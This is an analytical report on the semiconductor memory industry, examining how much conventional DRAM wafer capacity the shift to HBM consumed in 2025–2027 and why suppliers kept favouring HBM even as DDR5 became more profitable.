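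The 2.8 ratio also assumes that every die works. Larger dies are more likely to contain a random defect, and an HBM4 die has about four times the area of a 16-gigabit LPDDR5X die on the 1b node. If 95% of the smaller dies are free of defects, only about 82% of the larger ones are. That alone would raise the ratio from 2.8 to 3.2. The real effect is smaller, because both kinds of die have spare cells that can replace faulty ones.

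### How much stacking loses

In a finished stack, one bad layer can make all the other dies useless. If each layer has the same chance of success, and failures in different layers are unrelated, the share of good stacks is the yield per layer raised to the number of layers:

stack yield = (yield per layer)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of DRAM dies bonded onto the base die. With 12 layers and a 99% yield per layer, 0.99¹² is 0.89, so about 11% of stacks fail.

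| DRAM layers | Good stacks at 99% per layer | Good stacks at 98% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 85% |
| 12 | 89% | 78% |
| 16 | 85% | 72% |

Each failed 12-layer stack wastes 12 DRAM dies that had already passed their tests. With a 99% yield per layer, a maker needs about 13% more DRAM dies than the good stacks contain. With a 98% yield, it needs 27% more. These losses raise the wafer estimate from 2.8 to about 3.1 at 99% and 3.5 at 98%, not counting any difference in the yields of single dies. Micron's claim that HBM4 takes more than three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM is therefore plausible.

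The formula leaves out repair. Makers can replace faulty cells with spare ones and route signals around some broken connections, so a fault in one layer doesn't always ruin the stack. Conventional repair relies on a limited number of spares in each DRAM die. At Hot Chips, Samsung proposed putting additional repair memory in the base die, which all the channels could share, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

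Other effects make tall stacks worse than the formula predicts. A slight tilt in one layer may be harmless, but tilts in several layers can add up and make the stack fail. A process that yields 99% per layer in an eight-layer stack may therefore yield less per layer in a 16-layer one. Heat is also harder to remove from a taller stack.

Shorter stacks waste less silicon, but the saving is modest. If Nvidia uses eight layers instead of twelve in Rubin Ultra, the same DRAM dies would produce about 4% more working HBM at a 99% yield per layer, or 8% more at 98%. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study from SK Hynix and the Illinois Institute of Technology, uses eight layers in its accelerator design, partly to save cost and power. According to the study, an HBM4 stack reaches its full bandwidth with only four layers.

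### Base dies from logic factories

The base die contains TSVs, the circuits that communicate with the processor, and test circuits. For HBM3E, makers generally used a DRAM process for the base die too. A DRAM process makes dense memory cells, but its transistors are larger and slower than those in processors, and it has fewer layers of wiring.

HBM4 has twice as many data lines, and each of them runs faster. Most makers have therefore moved the base die to a logic process, the kind used for processors. The smaller transistors save power and space. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung cut the voltage of the data connections from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4. The new base die also has room for a programmable test engine, which helps engineers find faults earlier and improve yields.

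Samsung makes its base dies on a 4-nanometre process in its foundry business, which produces logic chips. SK Hynix buys base dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes them on an older and cheaper 12-nanometre process. Micron makes its HBM4 base dies in its own factories. It will use TSMC for its first HBM4E product, according to the website Must Charts's notes on Bhatia's May talk.

Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026 (Samsung, 2026). By August, the base dies were taking up an estimated 50 to 60% of its 4-nanometre foundry capacity (Wang, 2026). HBM therefore competes for factory capacity with other logic chips as well as with ordinary DRAM. An industry source cited by TrendForce expects most base dies for the next generation, HBM4E, to use a more advanced 3-nanometre process.

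Making the base die in a logic factory slightly reduces the load on DRAM lines. In a 12-layer stack, the base die is one of 13 dies of similar size, so the move takes about 8% of the stack's silicon off those lines. The larger DRAM dies of HBM4 can easily cancel out this reduction. The base die has to be roughly as large as the DRAM dies above it, although its circuits don't need all that space. Samsung said at Hot Chips that most of a standard base die is passive wiring, and that it wants to use the area for functions that now take up space on the processor.

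### Checking the ratio against industry output

TrendForce estimates HBM's share at the end of 2026 at 22% of DRAM wafers and 9% of bits, which leaves conventional DRAM with 78% of wafers and 91% of bits. The industry-wide trade ratio, or HBM's wafer use per bit relative to conventional DRAM's, is therefore (22 ÷ 9) ÷ (78 ÷ 91), or about 2.9. Dividing 22 by 9 alone gives only 2.4 because it compares HBM with all DRAM, including HBM itself.

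| End of year | HBM share of wafers | HBM share of bits | Implied trade ratio | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 | 2.3 to 2.8 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 to 3.1 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 | 2.7 to 3.1 |

The shares are TrendForce's June 2026 estimates, and the ranges show how far the results could move if each share is correct to the nearest percentage point. The results are close to Micron's figure, but they are weaker evidence than independent measurements of wafers and bits would be, because TrendForce may have calculated HBM bits from HBM wafers using assumptions about density and yield similar to Micron's.

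The industry ratio is also lower than it would be against new DDR5 alone, because conventional DRAM includes DDR4 and other products made on older lines. Micron's HBM4 uses the 1-beta node, while its newer 1-gamma node fits 30% more bits into the same area, according to AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. A ratio of three against DDR5 on 1-beta would be 3.9 against DDR5 on 1-gamma.

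Delays in production have the opposite effect. The HBM that makers finish at the end of a year comes from wafers they started months earlier, when HBM had a smaller share of wafers. Making TSVs and thinning the wafers lengthens this delay. TrendForce expects HBM's wafer share to rise by about one percentage point a quarter in 2026 and two in 2027. If bit output lags wafer starts by one quarter, the implied ratio falls from 2.9 to 2.7 for 2026 and to 2.6 for 2027.

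TrendForce's figures support a ratio somewhat below three for the industry's whole mix of products, which is compatible with Micron's higher figure for new DDR5. They don't show whether the ratio will keep rising in 2027, as Micron expects. An HBM4E die will hold 32 gigabits instead of 24, and Micron plans to make it on its 1-gamma process. TrendForce expects HBM dies to get larger too. If the new die is less than a third larger than the HBM4 die, each wafer will hold more gigabits of HBM, and the ratio will rise only if the capacity of an ordinary DRAM wafer grows even faster or more HBM fails in production.

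## How much ordinary DRAM the shift to HBM removed

The trade ratio is the amount of conventional DRAM lost for each gigabyte of HBM. The total loss also depends on how many wafers the makers used for HBM and what they would otherwise have done with those wafers.

### Converting a line

HBM4 needs a recent process node, 1b or 1c. A line that makes DDR5 or LPDDR5X on the same node can form HBM's memory cells with the same machines, but an old DDR4 line would first have to move to a newer node. HBM therefore takes capacity from the lines that produce the most memory per wafer. *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, June 2026) reported that market watchers expected Samsung to expand its 1c production for HBM4. Micron planned to make most of its bits on its 1-gamma node in the second half of 2026, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).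 HBM4E will use that node too, so from 2027 Micron's HBM will compete for wafers with its newest DDR5.

The maker then has to add machines for TSVs, thinning and stacking. Experience with these steps also affects output. In March 2024, TrendForce forecast that Micron's HBM capacity would reach only about 20,000 wafers a month that year, roughly half of what the industry had expected. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* attributes the shortfall mainly to Micron's inexperience with TSVs. Finished stacks also have to pass each customer's tests. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) names yield and certification as the near-term limits on HBM supply.

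TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026) cites estimates from the Korean newspaper ETNews that Micron could process 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025 and would reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026. On these estimates, adding some 50,000 wafers a month takes Micron about a year, even with equipment orders brought forward and installation sped up. Across the industry, HBM's share of wafer input grew by about one percentage point per quarter in 2026, which means very roughly 22,000 more HBM wafers a month each quarter.

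Equipment for making TSVs takes up space in the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a factory processes its wafers, leaving less room for equipment to start more wafers. In December 2025, Micron said it needed more cleanroom space to meet demand for HBM, and that this space was taking longer to build across regions. By June 2026, some makers were converting NAND flash cleanrooms to DRAM, according to Micron.

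HBM also takes a share of DRAM investment. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that capital spending on DRAM would rise about 14%, from $53.7 billion in 2025 to $61.3 billion in 2026. It expected little effect on bit output, because makers were spending more on finer nodes, taller stacks and HBM than on extra capacity. Some of that money and floor space could have gone toward making more DDR5 wafers. Estimates based on HBM's share of existing wafers omit this lost output, which is much harder to measure.

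### HBM wafers at each maker

Estimates of Samsung's HBM production differ. The Korean newspaper Chosun Daily reported in September 2026 that Samsung was processing about 150,000 HBM wafers a month, half of them for HBM4. Seoul Economic Daily gave an average of about 180,000 a month for 2026 and expected about 250,000 in 2027, according to 卜 (2026), in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%*. Because Samsung was expanding HBM production, the average for the year should be no higher than the September level, so the newspapers' sources either disagree or count wafers differently. ETNews put both Samsung and SK Hynix at 150,000 to 200,000 a month.

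| Maker | HBM wafers a month, 2024 forecast | HBM wafers a month, 2026 | All DRAM wafers a month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 130,000 | 150,000–200,000 | about 650,000 |
| SK Hynix | 120,000–125,000 | 150,000–200,000 | 550,000–600,000 |
| Micron | 20,000 | about 100,000 by year-end | – |

TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity in 2H26 to Match Samsung* (2025) projects the total for Samsung and the higher total for SK Hynix. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026) gives the lower figure for SK Hynix, which includes about 200,000 wafers a month at its factory in Wuxi, China.

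HBM thus takes 23% to 31% of Samsung's DRAM wafers and 25% to 36% of SK Hynix's. If SK Hynix makes all its HBM outside Wuxi, HBM uses around half of the wafers at its other factories. According to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), HBM also made up a larger share of SK Hynix's shipped bits in the second quarter than of Samsung's or Micron's, which held back the rise in SK Hynix's average price.

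The three companies' HBM lines together handle 400,000 to 500,000 wafers a month, or 18% to 22% of the roughly 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month implied by the CSIS figures.

### HBM's share of all DRAM wafers

Three published estimates of HBM's share fall in or near that range.

| Date of estimate | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Wafer output in the year | 19% | 23% | – |
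| June 2026 | Wafer input at the end of the year | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| September 2026 | Wafer capacity | – | about 20% | nearly 30% |

The February and June estimates both come from TrendForce, the earlier one as quoted by Mochizuki. The difference in timing doesn't explain why the February figures are higher, because HBM's share was rising, so its average over a year should be lower than its share at the end of that year. The fact that one estimate measures output and the other input doesn't explain it either. HBM wafers take longer to finish, so HBM's share of output should lag behind its share of input.

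TrendForce probably cut its estimate for 2026 because it revised its data or changed what it counted. The June figures, for instance, include only HBM wafers from the top three suppliers. Makers moving some capacity back to DDR5 could explain the lower estimate for 2026, but not why the 2025 figure also fell by a point. The change matters little here, because HBM gains four percentage points during 2026 in both versions.

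The September estimate comes from Kim Taewoo, an executive vice president at Samsung. 东方财富网's *三星高管：预计明年HBM将占DRAM全球产能近三成* (2026) reports that he meant HBM's share of DRAM makers' total wafer capacity. His current figure of about 20% fits TrendForce's June estimates, which would put HBM at about 21% by the end of September if its share rose steadily. His forecast for 2027 also agrees with TrendForce's. This agreement is weak confirmation because Samsung's executives read the same market research as others in the industry.

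Commercial Times also arrived at nearly 20%, but as AI's share of world DRAM capacity, counting both HBM and GDDR7. According to TrendForce, it assumed that a gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and a gigabyte of GDDR7 1.7 times as much. It applied these multipliers to the 3 exabytes of HBM and GDDR7 it projected for cloud computing, then divided the result by its figure of 40 exabytes for world capacity. A share of nearly 20% means that the 3 exabytes take as much capacity as almost 8 exabytes of ordinary DRAM, which is possible only if more than half of them are GDDR7. If they were all HBM, AI's share would be 30%. The match with HBM's share of wafers is therefore probably a coincidence.

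### What the HBM wafers could have yielded

Suppose the industry makes 100 units of memory at the end of 2026. By TrendForce's June estimates, 9 units are HBM, from 22% of the wafers, and 91 are conventional DRAM, from the other 78%. Each percentage point of wafers used for conventional DRAM yields 91 ÷ 78, or about 1.17 units. At the same rate, the HBM wafers would have yielded about 26 units:

22 × (91 ÷ 78) ≈ 26

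That is 28% more conventional DRAM than the industry made. It isn't the size of the shortage, because most of those wafers had already gone to HBM before 2026. Without HBM, AI companies would also have needed other memory for their accelerators, and memory makers might have started fewer wafers.

The change during 2026 is more useful for explaining that year's shortage. If HBM had stayed at 18% of wafers, conventional DRAM would have had 82% of them instead of 78%, and its output would have been about 5% higher (82 ÷ 78). For every 100 units of memory it produced, the industry would have made 4.7 more of conventional DRAM and 1.6 fewer of HBM. At the third quarter's volume of about 13 exabytes, the extra conventional DRAM would have been about 0.6 exabytes a quarter, enough for 50 million phones with 12 GB each.

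TrendForce rounds its shares to whole percentages, so the 5% could be from about 4% to 6%. The estimate also assumes that the HBM wafers would have produced as much DRAM as the average conventional wafer, but they would probably have produced more, since the industry-wide ratio of 2.9 includes DRAM from older lines. Micron's own ratio is above three, and Commercial Times assumed four.

| Trade ratio | Conventional DRAM lost to all HBM | Conventional DRAM lost to HBM's growth in 2026 |
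|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 28% | 5% |
| 3 | 30% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 35% | 6% |
| 4 | 40% | 7% |

The percentages are the lost DRAM divided by the conventional DRAM that the industry actually made. Even at a ratio of four, the growth of HBM in 2026 removed an amount equal to about 7% of that output.

If HBM's share of capacity rises from 20% to 30%, conventional DRAM's share of wafers falls from 80% to 70%, which reduces its output by 12.5% if the total number of wafers and the yield of each stay the same. Some news reports exaggerate this loss by counting the trade ratio twice. 卜 wrote that the squeeze on conventional DRAM could be two to three times as large as the change in HBM's share. The 10% of wafers that moved would produce only about a third as much HBM as they had produced of conventional DRAM. This is one reason HBM stays scarce, but it doesn't take any more wafers away from DDR5.

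TrendForce forecasts that HBM will take up 30% of wafers at the end of 2027, which would make the loss larger. Conventional output would then be about 10% lower than if HBM had stayed at 22%.

### The 4% gap

In February 2026, Mochizuki cited an estimate by the Chinese brokerage GF Securities of a 4% gap between DRAM supply and demand. That gap is about as large as the 5% that conventional DRAM lost to HBM's growth in 2026, so HBM's growth could have been enough to turn a balanced market into the shortage GF Securities estimated.

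The two figures are only roughly comparable, however. GF Securities did not allow for low inventories in some industries, so the real imbalance was probably larger than 4%. Buyers with low stocks need memory to restock as well as for their current products. Demand also kept growing after February. Micron's chief executive said at the end of September that industry demand had strengthened further since the company's June earnings call, according to *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* (鲍, 2026).

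The 5% also applies to the end of 2026, when HBM's share was highest. If that share rose steadily from 18% to 22%, it averaged 20% over the year. Holding it at 18% would then have added only 2.5% to the year's conventional output, which is less than the gap. But TrendForce's February figures cover whole years, and the rise in HBM's share from 19% to 23% implies a 5% loss of conventional output for all of 2026.

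Keeping HBM at 18% would also have left AI companies with less HBM when they already could not get enough. The 4.7 extra units of conventional DRAM would have come with 1.6 fewer units of HBM, a net gain of about 3. If GF Securities counted HBM as part of DRAM, that gain would not have closed the gap. Part of the shortage would have moved from phone and PC makers to accelerator buyers.

### Slower growth in conventional DRAM

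The output of conventional DRAM still grew in 2026, even though each wafer used for an Nvidia GPU's HBM was one denied to a mid-range phone or a laptop, a trade-off that the market research firm IDC calls a "zero-sum game". When HBM's share of bits rises from 8% to 9%, the share of conventional DRAM falls from 92% to 91%. Conventional output would then shrink only if the industry's total output grew by less than about 1%, and every forecast of growth was far higher.

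| Growth in all DRAM, 2026 | Implied growth in conventional DRAM | Implied growth in HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | 9–14% | 24–29% |
| 16% | 15% | 31% |
| 20% | 19% | 35% |
| 23% | 22% | 38% |

The lowest forecast is Commercial Times's estimate of capacity growth. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) forecasts supply growth of 16%, which it describes as below historical norms. In December 2025, Micron expected industry shipments to grow by around 20%. In June 2026, it raised this to the low to mid-20s, for which the table uses 23%. Micron's June figure is probably the best, since almost half the year was over by then. But shipments can include chips from stock, so production may have grown a little less.

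Conventional DRAM output probably grew at a similar rate in 2025. Micron put that year's growth in total DRAM demand in the low 20s percent, and TrendForce estimated that HBM demand rose by more than 130%. If total supply grew by 22%, HBM supply grew by 130%, and HBM made up 8% of the year's bits, conventional output rose by about 17%. Growth in 2026 was slightly faster than that by Micron's June figure and slightly slower by IDC's, so neither suggests a collapse.

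Had HBM stayed at 18% of wafers, the 22% increase in conventional DRAM would have been about 28%. The makers achieved the 22% with a smaller share of wafers than the year before, mainly by moving to finer nodes. In its *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* (2026), TrendForce likewise expected conventional DRAM to grow through better technology while new capacity went mostly to HBM.

Total DRAM supply can rise without phones and PCs getting more memory, because servers also use conventional DRAM. Micron expected data centres to receive more than twice as many DRAM bits in 2026 as in 2024. Total shipments grew by about half over those two years, if the growth rates of 22% and 23% are right. If data centres took 40 of every 100 units in 2024 and then exactly doubled their purchases, everyone else's supply would have grown from 60 units to 70, or 17% in two years. If data centres took 50 units in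 2024, everyone else would have received no more in 2026 than in 2024.

### The 70% forecast and the supply of HBM

TrendForce forecast that HBM demand would grow by 70% in 2026. If HBM's share of DRAM output rises from 8% to 9%, supply could match that growth only if total output grew by about half (1.70 × 8 ÷ 9 = 1.51). These shares are rounded, but even a rise from 7.5% to 9.5% would require total output to grow by 34%, well above Micron's figure in the low to mid-20s percent. If total output grows by 23%, HBM supply grows by 38%, or by 56% with the most favourable rounding.

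The wafer figures also suggest slower growth. If total wafer input stays the same, a rise in HBM's share from 18% to 22% means about 22% more HBM wafers. Makers would then need nearly 40% more memory from each wafer to produce 70% more HBM. Better yields could provide some of that. Green Economy, a Korean publication cited by TrendForce, reported that Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from about 60% to nearly 80% within six months, which would give about a third more good HBM4 per wafer. But Samsung used only half of its HBM wafers for HBM4, and HBM4 dies are larger than the HBM3E dies they replace without holding more memory.

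Timing probably accounts for part of the difference. The 70% forecast compares whole years, while TrendForce's shares are for the ends of years. HBM output rose steeply during 2025, so its average share of bits that year must have been lower than the 8% it reached in December. If HBM averaged 6.5% of bits in 2025 and 8.5% in 2026, and total bit output grew by 23%, HBM output would have grown by 61%. These averages are guesses, but they show that growth in HBM supply for the whole year could have come fairly close to the forecast.

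The sources best support a simpler explanation, that the 70% describes demand rather than supply. TrendForce (2026) estimated HBM demand from shipments of AI chips, so its figures measure how much memory those chips need. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025, so a customer who wanted more after that had to wait for Micron to raise its output.

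## Why makers favoured HBM, and how the profit ranking reversed

To get the most revenue from full factories, a memory maker compares what each product brings in per wafer:

revenue per wafer = good bits per wafer × price per bit

HBM yields about a third as many good bits per wafer as DDR5, so it must sell for about three times as much per gigabit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. It brings in more only while its price premium (its price per gigabit divided by DDR5's) is higher than the trade ratio (DDR5's good bits per wafer divided by HBM's).

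| HBM price premium | HBM revenue per wafer, as a share of DDR5's, at a trade ratio of 3 | The same at a trade ratio of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 167% | 143% |
| 4 | 133% | 114% |
| 3 | 100% | 86% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 1 | 33% | 29% |

If HBM takes three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits, it earns a third to two thirds more revenue per wafer when it sells for four to five times DDR5's price per bit. At one to two times DDR5's price, HBM earns only a third to two thirds as much per wafer as DDR5.

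HBM also costs more to make because it needs TSVs, base dies, stacking and extra testing. If these add costs equal to 20% of a DDR5 wafer's revenue, an HBM wafer needs 20% more revenue than a DDR5 wafer to earn the same profit, which raises the break-even premium from 3 to 3.6. The extra costs matter less when DDR5 is expensive. If the price of DDR5 tripled, they would equal only about 7% of a DDR5 wafer's revenue, and the break-even premium would fall to 3.2.

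### How DDR5 overtook HBM

In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). At a trade ratio of three, a maker that moved a wafer from DDR5 to HBM therefore gained more than a third in revenue. But if HBM prices stayed the same, a one-third rise in DDR5 prices would be enough to erase the gain if HBM had started at four times the price of DDR5, and a two-thirds rise would be enough if it had started at five times.

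The makers negotiated most of their 2026 HBM prices before that increase. Nvidia was the first customer to open talks for 2026, in May 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Buyers had more bargaining power because they held healthy stocks and suppliers were competing to fill their HBM lines, and the first HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below those for 2025. By September, Samsung had completed HBM3E certification with a major customer, and TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* described intense competition over price and market share.

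The market changed in the third quarter of 2025, when cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and built up their stocks of server DDR5. DDR5 prices then rose every quarter, while annual contracts limited increases in HBM prices, though suppliers renegotiated some of the cheapest HBM3E contracts. In October, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to fall in 2026, but by December it forecast a slight rise for HBM3E.

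TrendForce also predicted in December that HBM3E's price premium over DDR5 would shrink from "four to five times" to "one to two times" by the end of 2026. It used these figures for how much "higher" the HBM price was, so the second could mean two to three times the DDR5 price. Even on that reading, HBM would at best match DDR5's revenue per wafer at a trade ratio of three.

Analysts' average forecasts in January 2026 implied a similar change. Jishnu and Ansari reported that analysts expected conventional DRAM prices to rise that year by 116% at Samsung, 78% at SK Hynix and 54% at Micron, but HBM prices to rise by only 8%, 1% and 22%, respectively. If each maker's HBM had started at four times the price of its conventional DRAM, that ratio would have fallen to 2.0 at Samsung, 2.3 at SK Hynix and 3.2 at Micron. Jishnu and Ansari still cited HBM's higher margins as the reason makers preferred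 it, which explains the makers' choices in 2025 but was becoming outdated when the article appeared.

In June, TrendForce dated the reversal to the first quarter of 2026. It estimated revenue per wafer from die sizes, yields and prices per gigabit, and found that 64 GB DDR5 server modules (RDIMMs) had overtaken HBM in revenue and profitability. The comparison covers only one valuable type of server memory, so it doesn't prove that every phone or PC chip had become more profitable than HBM.

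According to S&P Global (2026), Samsung's management described the same reversal for conventional DRAM as a whole. It said on its first-quarter earnings call that margins were better than on HBM and that it expected the gap to narrow in 2027. This is stronger evidence than an outside estimate because Samsung knows its own costs.

By August, HBM's profitability trailed DDR5's by roughly 40 percentage points, according to an estimate from the Korean news site Bloter cited in TrendForce News' *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). If this refers to profit margins, the gap in profit per wafer was even larger. Suppose a DDR5 wafer cost $100 to make and an HBM wafer $150, with margins of 80% and 40%. The DDR5 wafer would sell for $500 and earn a profit of $400, while the HBM wafer would sell for $250 and earn $100, a quarter as much.

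Company revenues give a rough check. By Bernstein's estimates, HBM made up about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14% of SK Hynix's in the third quarter of 2026, but it took 23% to 31% and 25% to 36% of their wafers. At the low end for Samsung, an HBM wafer brought in 46% as much as a conventional one:

(12 ÷ 23) ÷ (88 ÷ 77) ≈ 0.46

At the high end it brought in 30%. The range for SK Hynix is 29% to 49%. The true figures are probably somewhat higher because HBM output lags wafer starts, but still far below 100%.

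By then HBM had lost its price premium. TrendForce puts its average price for 2026 at $1.67 a gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Counterpoint's average for all DRAM in the third quarter was $1.90. In November, the Korean financial daily 이데일리 still described HBM as less profitable than conventional DRAM (*범용 D램에 수익성 밀린 HBM…"내년엔 몸값 두배"*, 2026).

### Why HBM kept its wafers

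HBM's share of DRAM wafers rose from 18% to 22% during 2026, by TrendForce's estimates, even though DDR5 was more profitable. Revenue per wafer can therefore explain why makers moved to HBM in 2025, but not why they kept shifting wafers to it in 2026.

One reason makers favoured HBM is that they had already promised it to customers. Samsung said on 30 October 2025 that it had customers for all the HBM it planned to make in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics*. More orders were still coming in, and the company was considering whether to raise output. SK Hynix had also sold its 2026 production by then, and Micron finished allocating its own before the end of the year. All three had committed their HBM before DDR5 became more profitable. A maker that switched those wafers to DDR5 would have had to let down customers who were building accelerators around its memory.

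HBM has few customers. TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42% of HBM demand in 2027 and Google for 31%. Both also need large amounts of conventional DRAM for their servers, so a supplier that cut their HBM supply to earn more for one quarter could lose other business with them.

Micron aims to keep its share of the HBM market in line with its share of DRAM as a whole. On a call in June 2026, an analyst asked whether high prices tempted the company to make more conventional DRAM. Sumit Sadana, the chief business officer, replied that matching the two shares was a "strategic decision". He also wanted to keep serving customers outside data centres, who brought in almost 40% of revenue. This means Micron has to make more HBM when its competitors do, even if DDR5 is more profitable at the time. The company has come close to matching the shares, with 18% of HBM revenue in the second quarter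 and about 21% of DRAM revenue in the third.

The makers were also competing to get HBM4 through their customers' tests, because a supplier that falls behind can lose orders for much of a product generation. Samsung had fallen behind with HBM3E, and its plans for 2026 gave priority to HBM4 and to expanding the 1c capacity used to make it, according to Blocks and Files' *Samsung sees HBM-driven memory revenue peak*. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin in March, and Otto reports that Micron was increasing output about twice as fast as it had with twelve-layer HBM3E.

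Large orders depended on this race. Counterpoint expects Samsung's share of HBM shipments to rise from 32% in 2026 to 40% in 2027, and SK Hynix's to fall from 47% to 39%, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. A maker that gave up HBM capacity in 2026 would also have had less HBM to sell at the higher prices expected for 2027.

A large move back to DDR5 would have lowered the price that made DDR5 attractive. If the makers together had moved a tenth of their HBM wafers to DDR5 at the end of 2026, conventional output would have risen by nearly 3% (2.2 ÷ 78). A fall of about 3% in conventional DRAM prices would have cancelled the extra revenue. Such a fall is plausible, because prices had multiplied during a shortage that GF Securities put at 4%. The argument is weaker for a maker acting alone, because it would have kept the revenue from its extra DDR5 while its competitors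 bore most of the loss from lower prices.

### Capacity moved back to DDR5

Some wafers did return to conventional DRAM. TrendForce said in December 2025 that "some suppliers" were shifting capacity to DDR5, but didn't name them. It also reported a switch at SK Hynix in June 2026, but customers were slow to approve the company's HBM4 at the time, so the switch doesn't show that profit alone would have persuaded SK Hynix to give up HBM orders.

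SK Hynix reported growth in both HBM and DDR5 in the third quarter. It said it was now shipping HBM4 in full and that a large increase in server DDR5 sales had led its DRAM growth, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. It plans to sell more DDR5 and SOCAMM, a removable LPDDR5 module for AI servers, but it is also bringing its M15X factory in Cheongju to full capacity by the end of the year to make more HBM4. SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter.

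Samsung was mainly adding HBM capacity. Its HBM lines can process 180,000 wafers a month, and TrendForce expects this to reach 280,000 by the end of 2027. 许 reports that most of the DRAM capacity Samsung adds in 2027 will probably go to HBM, while its conventional output grows mainly through finer process nodes. Micron's policy was to match its share of the HBM market to its share of the DRAM market, which left it little room for a lasting shift toward either HBM or conventional DRAM.

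HBM still gained wafers across the industry over the year, since the transfers back to DDR5 were smaller than HBM's expansion elsewhere. The transfers may have eased the shortage a little, but their main effect was probably on the next round of price talks, because they showed buyers that makers could put HBM wafers to other uses.

### How the threat to switch raised HBM prices

Talks over HBM for 2027 began in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook*. Suppliers now had the stronger bargaining position because they could earn more by selling server memory instead. A year earlier, a maker that refused Nvidia's price risked empty HBM lines or lower revenue from DDR5. TrendForce expected suppliers to allocate their wafers according to the HBM prices they obtained.

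By 9 June, talks on 2027 HBM contracts had stalled. Suppliers wanted an HBM wafer to be worth as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026). Son In-jun, an analyst at the Korean brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities, told an industry seminar in October that HBM has to be priced to match the profitability of ordinary DRAM because the two products share production capacity.

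Nvidia could also afford to pay more for HBM. It reportedly planned to raise the prices of its Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell servers by over 15% in early 2027. The research firm Fubon estimated that Nvidia could keep a gross margin of 75% to 80% by raising its own prices, even if the cost of HBM nearly doubled between HBM3E and HBM4. Sean notes that Nvidia's supply commitments grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to the end of October, mostly because of memory purchases planned over several years.

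Forecasts for 2027 rose quickly during the HBM price talks. In June, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for Samsung's HBM price increase from 14% to 44% because it expected high spot prices for conventional DRAM to influence the talks (龙, *高盛6月DRAM调查*). In July, industry sources said HBM prices could more than double (Han, 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027*). UBS forecast a smaller increase in August, but TrendForce forecast one of more than 100% in September (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*).

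| Forecast made in 2026 | Source of forecast | Rise in HBM prices in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before late June | Goldman Sachs, for Samsung | 14% |
| Late June | Goldman Sachs, for Samsung | 44% |
| July | Industry sources | More than 100% |
| August | UBS | About 79% |
| September | TrendForce | 121% |
| October | Goldman Sachs, for the main suppliers | 100% to 160% |
| November | TrendForce | 122% |

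In November, TrendForce forecast that the average price would rise from $1.67 to $3.70 a gigabit. Both figures were about 4% lower than those it gave in early October, $1.74 and $3.84, but the expected increase changed little.

Some of the increase comes from a shift toward HBM4, which costs more than HBM3E. TrendForce expects HBM4 to grow from 31% of HBM shipments in 2026 to 51% in 2027. It puts the price of HBM4 at a minimum of $2.05 a gigabit in 2026 and at $3 to $5.50 in 2027, according to *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'* (장, 2026). If HBM4 averaged $2.05 in 2026, other HBM must have averaged about $1.50 to bring the overall price to $1.67. At those prices, the 2027 mix would average $1.78, only about 7% more. Most of the forecast rise therefore comes from higher prices for each product. HBM3E would go from about $1.50 to between $2.30 and $2.50.

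Reports of actual contract prices disagree. At a memory conference in August, people in the industry told the investment bank Cantor that SK Hynix had agreed to sell HBM4 to Nvidia for $32 a gigabyte ($4 a gigabit), to Broadcom for $36 ($4.50) and to AMD for $40 ($5), as 박 (2026) reported in *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. In October, however, 권 reported that SK Hynix had renegotiated the price of some HBM4 that it had first offered for less, and had reached only the low $3 range. Son reported that Samsung's contracts ranged from about $4 to the high $4s. Neither company has confirmed any of these prices, which may refer to different customers or volumes.

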